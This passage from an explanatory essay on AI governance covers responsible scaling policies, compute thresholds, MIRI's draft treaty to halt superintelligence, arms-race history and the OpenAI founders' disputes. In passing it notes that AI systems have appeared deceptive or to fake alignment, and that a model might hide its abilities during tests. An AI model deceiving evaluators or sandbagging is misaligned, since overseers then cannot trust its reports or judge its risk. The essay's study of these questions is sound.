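In September 2023, Barnes's team proposed a way for companies to adopt such thresholds voluntarily. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that states what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. The policy should name the abilities that would signal danger and the protections each requires. It should also explain how the developer will test for warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it is following the policy.

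Promises of this kind are conditional. If a model can do X, the developer must have Y in place before going on. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 post in favour of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), used the phrase "evaluation-gated scaling". The more common name, "if-then commitments", comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky gave the example of an AI that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model reached this level could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice.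 The developer would also have to protect the model's weights so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. If it could not do both, it should neither release nor store the model.

No one can test this condition directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build and release real weapons. Karnofsky described substitutes:

- Novices with the AI's help could attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty on something harmless.
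- A human expert could play the part of a future AI and advise novices by text message. This would reveal which steps they need most help with, and researchers could turn the conversations into quick tests for real models.
- Researchers could simply ask the AI questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that does well may still be far from the threshold.

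Most tests in use at the time were easier than the real task, so they were better at showing that a model was safe than that it was dangerous. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, so that developers would need safeguards in place once tests indicated that a model was close to the dangerous ability. A wide buffer makes developers adopt safeguards before they need them, while a narrow one may leave them without safeguards when they do.

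A conditional commitment is politically attractive mainly because people can sign it without agreeing on when the danger will come. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million a year once a model reaches the threshold, and nothing before. An executive who puts the chance of reaching it next year at 90% expects to spend $90 million and thinks the protection is urgent. Another, who puts it at 2%, expects to spend $2 million plus the cost of the tests, which is a cheap way to show that he takes safety seriously. Both can accept the commitment, even though they could disagree for years about a proposal to stop immediately. In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that a "much broader consensus" would form around conditional pausing than around an immediate pause, and that it would make good regulation easier to pass. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted this to him in 2026 when they argued about what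 he had originally promised.

The executives still have to agree that the ability would be dangerous and that the test detects it. The second also signed partly because he doesn't expect the commitment to take effect, so his signature is weak evidence that he would accept the consequences if it did. He may prefer to dispute the test. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a similar complaint about the whole field. It argues that if people had written down in 2020 which developments should lead to a pause, they might have listed an AI that appears deceptive or only pretends to be aligned. AI systems have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Nobody made those promises, so this doesn't prove that real ones would fail, but it suggests that people easily get used to an ability that once seemed alarming.

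Others disliked waiting for a condition at all. When *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggested a version for states, a critic asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. That depends on how wide the buffer is and how suddenly abilities appear. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden jumps has little reason to expect a test to give useful warning.

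METR also allowed for careful developers stopping while careless ones continued. A policy could let a developer continue if it thought the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In the first version of the game, this clause does no harm if the developers can see each other's choices, since neither wants to break the pause first. If they can't, a mistaken suspicion is enough for one to invoke the clause and the other to follow.

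Both METR and Karnofsky therefore treated voluntary policies as preparation for laws. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper suggested a year or two of voluntary promises, then industry standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps as soon as the methods were ready for formal standards. Christiano went further in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, writing that the risk was large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

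### Computation as a cheap stand-in for ability

A regulator cannot put every AI system through weeks of expert testing, so it needs a simpler way to decide which ones deserve attention, preferably before anyone builds them. The usual measure is the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is a level of training computation that triggers legal or treaty requirements.

The quantity is easy to estimate. For example, if a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 10^15 operations a second but is busy only 40% of the time, the total is

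20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

An inspector can calculate the compute used in a training run from the hardware and the schedule, without access to the model or a judgment of how dangerous it is. The developer also knows the figure before training starts, while a capability evaluation requires a model that already exists. A clever model might hide its abilities during a test, but it cannot change how many chips its developer used.

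Computation can stand in for capability because training with more of it has generally produced more capable models. But as methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. At the rate Ngo had cited, a 44-fold gain in seven years, a developer could match the 20,000-chip run seven years later with about 450 of the same chips. Regulators would have to lower a threshold meant to cover models with a particular ability by the same factor, or increasingly dangerous systems would fall below it. Lowering it would bring smaller developers under the rules and move enforcement closer to the control of individual GPUs that Yudkowsky had worried about.

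A compute threshold also misses improvements made after training. METR counted better tools, instructions and fine-tuning as forms of scaling because they can make a model more capable with little extra computation. A small model specialised for biology might be dangerous, while a mediocre chatbot might have used a large amount of computation. It therefore makes sense to use the threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what their developers must do. A harmless project above the threshold then loses some time and money, but a dangerous one below it still goes untested.

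Some people wanted direct limits on the computation used in training runs. A critic of conditional commitments argued in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such limits need no complicated testing and had more political support than rules that depend on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen support for making developers report large training runs, but almost none for capping them. Several laws use computation thresholds, mostly to determine which developers must meet certain duties.

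### Did the argument of 2022 lead to this tool?

The people involved are the best evidence that it did. Christiano, who had rejected pivotal acts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and Karnofsky both advised Barnes's team. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design of responsible scaling policies, and credited Karnofsky and Chris Painter with helping decide how to present them.

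Karnofsky's ideas also developed fairly continuously. In September 2022 he wanted people to work out how to tell how dangerous an AI system is. His December essay for general readers sketched a sequence in which people develop tests, leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems the tests show to be dangerous, and newer companies feel pressure to do the same. Governments would eventually put similar principles into regulations and treaties. Two months later he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would help the Alignment Research Center and others develop safety standards, backed by "a systematic evaluation regime". Barnes described much the same plan that year.

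The sequence of events doesn't show that the dispute about pivotal acts caused the turn to tests and thresholds. Barnes argued from the mistakes and pressures that might lead a company to build something dangerous, without mentioning pivotal acts, and METR's acknowledgements don't name Critch. Karnofsky's imagined agency had no fixed triggers, so "if X, then Y" rules departed from part of his earlier thinking. He also mentioned in February 2023 that some AI companies were already keen to regulate themselves, which gave him a practical reason to write rules they could adopt.

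Testing had other origins as well. Karnofsky recalled in 2026 that there was already a lot of interest in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities when he and METR began to promote scaling policies. He added that testing had probably attracted more resources than conditional commitments at every point, since it has many uses that don't depend on them. He said he had wanted to give companies a reason to hurry with their safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to spread a common understanding of the risks. He denied that a substantial voluntary pause had been a core goal of the policies.

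Researchers would have tested AI systems for dangerous abilities without Critch's posts, and probably without the whole debate about pivotal acts. But two of the people who had argued for spreading responsibility among many actors then helped give the tests an additional use, which was to help those actors decide when to intervene. This use was familiar by 2025, when a METR speaker in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* described setting thresholds for information security as a common answer to the question of what evaluations are for.

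## A treaty to halt development: the later position of the pivotal act's proponents

In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and MIRI explained why governments would probably fail to stop all AI developers. From 2023, while Karnofsky and METR were working out when a developer should stop, Yudkowsky and MIRI campaigned for an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI outright. Supporters of capability thresholds would instead let development continue until a test revealed danger.

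### From alignment research to a shutdown

Yudkowsky made his case in the 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted allied nuclear powers to be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange, if necessary, to prevent large AI training runs. He thought people who had just heard about the danger and sensibly wondered whether anyone should build such AI deserved an honest account of what stopping it would take.

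In the same year, MIRI's new chief executive, Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI now aimed to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would be enough.

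In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In their view, training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, and developers cannot reliably choose which things. A review on the legal site Lawfare repeats their analogy that evolution favoured people who survive and reproduce, yet people crave ice cream and Doritos. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky thought that progress in alignment or interpretability did not change this conclusion. If he is right, better tests of what a model can do would not help much, because nobody would know how to make the next one safe.

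### Four ways the world might respond

MIRI's governance team had compared the alternatives in May 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the monitoring, laws and institutions they would need to stop AI development on demand. Later they use this "Off Switch" to impose a worldwide moratorium, which might last for decades.
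- **US National Project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. This is close to a pivotal act by a state.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies carry on with little government interference, much as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

They rated each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

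| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher considered every scenario except the halt unacceptably dangerous. A national project would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, align its AI during a race, and then turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage without anyone seizing power at home. They had seen no credible account of how the light-touch world could last. They expected developers to release very capable models openly, and thought some weapons, especially biological ones, were much easier to make than to defend against. Mutual sabotage would work only if AI projects were secure enough to keep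 terrorists out but exposed enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them.

The ratings are the team's judgements, and the low ratings for a halt seem to assume that countries manage to arrange one. The team listed "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. Someone can therefore agree that a halt would be the best outcome and still doubt that it is the best goal to work towards, since a failed attempt would leave the world in one of the other three scenarios.

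An Off Switch also appeals to people who do not want a halt now. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had supported giving the world the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. But in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares advised against smaller steps that only keep a later shutdown possible. They thought the situation was already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it was too late.

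### What the draft agreement would ban

In November 2025 the governance team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with commentary on each article. It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. The two would form its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed, and a technical body would run inspections and update the rules. Members would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

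Nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, so the draft sets limits far below that point. The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The last column of the table below shows how long 16 Nvidia H100s, which were standard AI chips in 2025, would take to reach each limit if they were busy half the time.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
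|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned | 10 weeks |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | 2 years |

The 20,000-chip training run used earlier as an example would use sixty times as much computation as the highest limit allows. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better ones. For a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written permission on site.

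Scher and colleagues called their numbers best guesses. They compared the limits with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But they noted that a precedent shows only that countries can agree to such a measure, not that it will work.

### Better algorithms would undo a limit on computation

Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation required for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The figure Ngo had given Yudkowsky works out to a factor of about 1.7 a year.

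If the computation needed to train a model fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. A model that had needed 10^24 operations would then need about 4 × 10^22, and 16 chips could train it in 27 days instead of two years. To stretch the training back to two years, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 chips to less than one. They would soon be inspecting people's home computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

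The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would ban or monitor work on more efficient training, better AI chips, and methods of training AI across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimated that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to frontier development.

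They regretted having to restrict research but saw no way to avoid it. The restriction would mostly stop large, open efforts, because law-abiding researchers would leave the field and companies could no longer fund the work. The proponents conceded that it would be much weaker against a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers. Byrnes sees this as close to the whole problem. In a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence requires ideas more than computation, and that people can delay it but almost certainly cannot prevent it.

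### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The small number of companies involved makes this more practical. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them.

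Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could fit slow connections between chips to hinder training, which requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless and dangerous uses of AI are hard to tell apart.

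Hidden chips are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, were unsure about 1,000, and expected anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the arithmetic in the table, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Reaching 10^25, a level that about thirty models had passed by 2025, would take around four months. A government could therefore break the rules with little chance of detection by satellite, but it would struggle to overtake the largest projects of 2025 without better algorithms.

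The draft combines many sources of information, including sales records, spies and whistleblowers, and other members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Countries could also request inspections at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The two countries would have to rely on their intelligence services to watch each other, which the draft assumes they will do anyway.

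### A fixed limit or a test of ability

Scher and colleagues said they would have preferred to limit what an AI can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they wanted to stop dangerous models from being created. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it, as well as those who might train another.

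An example with invented figures shows how each method fails. Suppose that models become dangerous at 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a developer trains each new model with ten times as much computation as the last and tests it when training ends. The model trained with 10^26 operations passes. The next one, at 10^27, fails, but by then it exists and someone could steal it. Testing it repeatedly during training would catch the problem sooner, provided the testers could bring out all its abilities.

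A ban above 10^24 leaves a 300-fold margin in this example, but it would also forbid two generations of harmless models. With methods improving threefold a year, the margin would be gone in a little over five years, and no one could tell this from the limit itself. Testing ability takes a skilled examiner with access to one model, while enforcing a limit on computation requires inspectors to account for chips all over the world.

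The draft uses capability tests to adjust the limits. The technical body would test models from permitted runs to find out how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computation. Its director could lower a limit immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. If the limits had to fall every year, either government could refuse each time.

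MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, kept the 2025 figures. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, by November 2026 a run of 10^24 operations could produce roughly what had taken 3 × 10^24 (about the amount DeepSeek used) a year earlier. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026 and still maintained that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once.

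The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, the team did not think that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That assumption was becoming outdated by June 2026, when MIRI was reporting that an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which the team had expected to be harder than monitoring training.

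### Force against countries that refuse

Yudkowsky had asked Critch what violence his "AI immune system" would require against countries that rejected it. The draft agreement is explicit about the force it would allow. If there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on the facilities involved. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate.

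A country can leave with a year's notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters and could still be targeted. Non-members would not have agreed to any of these terms.

Critics had objected to such threats since the Time article. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues replied that states already attack what they see as grave threats, citing the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argued that written rules would make the consequences clearer and allow the coalition to limit the use of force. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, later presented the coalition as a defensive military alliance of former rivals.

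In the examples, the country attacked had no nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, is a less favorable precedent for the treaty, as its proponents acknowledged. The draft also lets a single member decide to attack, and the Executive Council reviews the decision afterwards. The most alarmed government could therefore act for everyone, which is the problem Bostrom and colleagues described. If that government were American or Chinese, it could presumably veto a finding against itself.

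In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. That is plausible, but force would be used against leaders who did not expect this, and they are also the most likely to regard an attack as unprovoked.

### How long it would last

The proposed treaty has no expiry date. Its drafters thought a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they wanted countries to be prepared for one lasting decades. They suggested lifting the restrictions only when alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and there was a consensus that their methods worked. They cautioned against relying on AI to shorten the pause by doing the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or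 too untrustworthy to be given it.

On LessWrong, readers of MIRI's announcement, *New Report*, discussed whether the treaty needed a better exit plan. Some preferred a rival proposal called "Plan A" and thought a gradual increase in AI's abilities would be safer than a thirty-year pause followed by a sudden jump. A defender of the treaty answered that governments able to choose the pace could still choose a slow one after the pause. That assumes they are still in control by then, and a coalition of rivals may not last thirty years.

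Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help a dictator. Scher and colleagues accepted that some of their measures were open to abuse but thought the alternative was worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence and managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

MIRI did not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon. It described a path that starts with the United States and China promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs before negotiating verified limits.

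### What became of the pivotal act

MIRI's two stated reasons for changing course suggest that it trusted AI less and had somewhat more hope for governments. The loss of confidence in alignment probably mattered more, since a ban does not depend on an aligned AI. In a discussion of his earlier views, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still not very optimistic about policy but that nothing else was left. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* described more productive conversations with policymakers but admitted that world leaders were far from coordinating a response.

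The proponents' goal changed less than their means. Soares had wanted an AI that could end the "acute risk period", and MIRI's 2024 strategy used the same phrase for what a large international project might achieve. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argued that MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, in the form of an international ban. Another, recalling conversations at MIRI, objected that its researchers had once thought such an act required an aligned AGI. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky's original definition did not require AI, although most of his examples did.

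Whether a ban would meet that definition depends on what people do with the time it gains. As Byrnes understood Yudkowsky's current view, a ban might gain a decade or two, after which humanity would need another plan. One candidate is to raise human intelligence so that better researchers can solve alignment, an idea already on Yudkowsky's original list of possible pivotal acts. In 2022 Bensinger thought a worldwide ban was impossible, but in June 2026 he co-wrote the MIRI newsletter that asked readers to urge their political representatives to support one.

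## Do plans for unilateral action provoke rivals?

Critch predicted that an AI company planning to shut down its rivals would frighten them into racing, and Christiano expected states to see such a company as a threat to their existence. Critch had no real case to point to, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from earlier arms races, the correspondence of OpenAI's founders, and what strategists expect the United States and China to do.

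### Racing against a rival who isn't

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, compared their fear with what Germany was doing. Hitler decided against a large atomic programme in June 1942, six months before American scientists achieved their first chain reaction. His experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the work would have used scarce materials and labour. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, also couldn't guarantee that the reaction would not ignite the atmosphere.

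The Americans kept working on the atomic bomb for three more years. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

Belfield found the same mistake in several later races:

| Race | What one side believed | What the other side was doing |
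|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1954–57 | The Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers | It had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all |
| Missiles, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 | It had four, against about forty American ones |
| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States was ahead and would cheat on the treaty banning them | President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 |

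In each case, the side that was afraid built up its own weapons. Belfield thinks the scientists' fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is necessarily a guess. The American project also helped the next rival, since Soviet spies took so much from it that the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the war.

These cases are good evidence that fear of a rival's monopoly can start a race. They are weaker evidence for Critch's claim that a plan to act alone causes the fear, because in most of them the rival had no such plan. The missile race comes closest to supporting his claim. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The boast helped persuade Americans that they were behind and frightened them into a build-up, although Khrushchev hadn't prepared to carry out the threat.

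Belfield also suggests that the Americans provoked the Soviet Union in October 1961 by announcing that they knew the truth about its missiles. Nine days later, the Soviets tested the largest nuclear bomb in history. They can't have built it in nine days, so the announcement can at most have affected their decision to test it.

One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. Given what the scientists knew in 1939, a Nazi bomb was a real possibility and would have been far worse than an unnecessary American one. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to start, but found it more troubling that they didn't stop. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen cases that supported his warning. People have also underestimated their rivals, as when American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb to take ten years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale, not trying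 to show that races are usually mistaken. His follow-up article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) says that not every sprint for a new weapon is a mistake.

The comparison with AI companies is also limited because the leading companies are now undoubtedly in a race. Belfield's first piece of advice, to make sure that you are really in one, is more useful for states. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An American government that assumed China was racing to build it might repeat Szilárd's mistake.

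### Why OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with Google

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. His reasoning about Google was much like Szilárd's about Germany.

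Musk was more frightened than Altman. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His remarks are poor evidence of what DeepMind intended. Two months later he wrote that power over AI should not belong to "any one company or person", and that this was why he and his co-founders had created OpenAI.

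He had also advised his colleagues that it is far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That may be sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, each will believe it is further behind than it is. The effects on spending began before OpenAI had published anything. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the new staff, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

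By 2017 OpenAI's founders were afraid of each other. They had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own a majority of the shares. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let Musk become a dictator himself. By Musk's account, he would control the company at first, but this would "change quickly", and he would end up with about a quarter of the votes on a board of sixteen. Sutskever and Brockman didn't trust him to give up control once the company was close to AGI.

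This is Christiano's objection on a small scale. Musk promised restraint, but his colleagues could not have checked whether he kept the promise until it was too late. They turned him down, and he left the board in 2018. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) ends its timeline of the quarrel with Musk founding a competitor, xAI, in March 2023.

The founders repeated much of this in court in 2026. Altman testified that they had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. Outside the jury's hearing, the judge observed that Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field despite AI's risks, as SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed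 them too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and didn't settle whose account was true.

Testimony from people suing each other deserves some suspicion, but the emails of 2015 and 2016 predate the quarrel and are strong evidence that fear of Google's control helped to create OpenAI. Fear of Google's carelessness also contributed. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk's testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity as long as AI survived. The case is weaker for xAI, because the sequence of events doesn't establish Musk's motive, and he could also have wanted money or revenge.

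The fear that somebody else might get AGI first was enough to make these people start rival companies, even without hearing of a plan to burn GPUs. That supports Critch's view of how rivals behave, but it also suggests that a company can't remove most of the fear by renouncing pivotal acts. Openly declaring a plan would presumably make the fear worse, because rivals would no longer have to guess at the company's intentions.

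### A national project

In July 2017, Brockman sent Musk a three-step path for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for the third step in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manuscript *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

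Aschenbrenner shared the critics' fear that a company could gain too much power. He thought the head of a private AI company might become able to overthrow the government, and that nobody outside the military chain of command should hold such a weapon. He also doubted that a start-up could keep Chinese spies from stealing its models. His proposed project would win the race against authoritarian states, prevent hostile countries and terrorists from using superintelligence, and shut down rogue systems created by other people's careless projects.

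Aschenbrenner used Szilárd's story too, but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his telling, Szilárd saw the danger early and slow officials delayed the bomb project by at least a year. Enrico Fermi, who led the work on the chain reaction, got only $6,000 at first, after months of waiting. Belfield's version ends with scientists who moved too fast because they were wrong about Germany. Both versions are accurate about what they include, but Aschenbrenner's leaves out the most important fact here, that Germany had given up on the bomb.

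Lawfare urged readers to scrutinize Aschenbrenner's assumptions, partly because he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* questions whether either country could keep a decisive lead for long. If that is right, a national project might frighten China without ever gaining the power that was supposed to justify the risk.

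Aschenbrenner himself expected a hostile reaction. He wrote that the United States would have to protect its data centres against sabotage or "outright attack".

### Sabotage as the answer to a bid for dominance

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory around that reaction. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers. They also considered the arrangement fairly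 safe and thought governments should make it more stable.

The prediction supports Christiano's point and extends it from companies to rival states, but it is inferred from nuclear strategy rather than from any observed case.

Delaney broke the argument into three claims and put a probability on each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
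2. If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

Delaney had several reasons for doubt. Even a superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, so China might feel safe enough to do nothing. It might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Finally, it would have to decide when to strike, and AI development, unlike a nuclear launch, offers no obvious moment. A country can enlarge its data centres a little at a time and never give its rivals a clear reason to attack. Delaney also answered this last objection. No rule states exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, and the uncertainty still deters Russia.

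Security is another difficulty for the theory, as MIRI's governance team had also pointed out. Delaney noted that making the deterrent work would mean building data centres in remote places and leaving them somewhat exposed to foreign hackers. Aschenbrenner wanted tight security so that nobody could steal a superintelligence. Such security makes theft harder, but it also makes it harder for rival governments to tell how far a project has got, and they may assume the worst.

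### Promises not to seize power

AI companies have begun to set written limits on their own power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. The constitution's criteria for legitimacy are whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether the action is open. A secret operation to destroy other companies' hardware would seem to fail all three.

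The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, took a similar position. It said that humanity should stay in control of how people use AI, and that OpenAI would not allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. These commitments are broader and less exact than a ban on seizing power.

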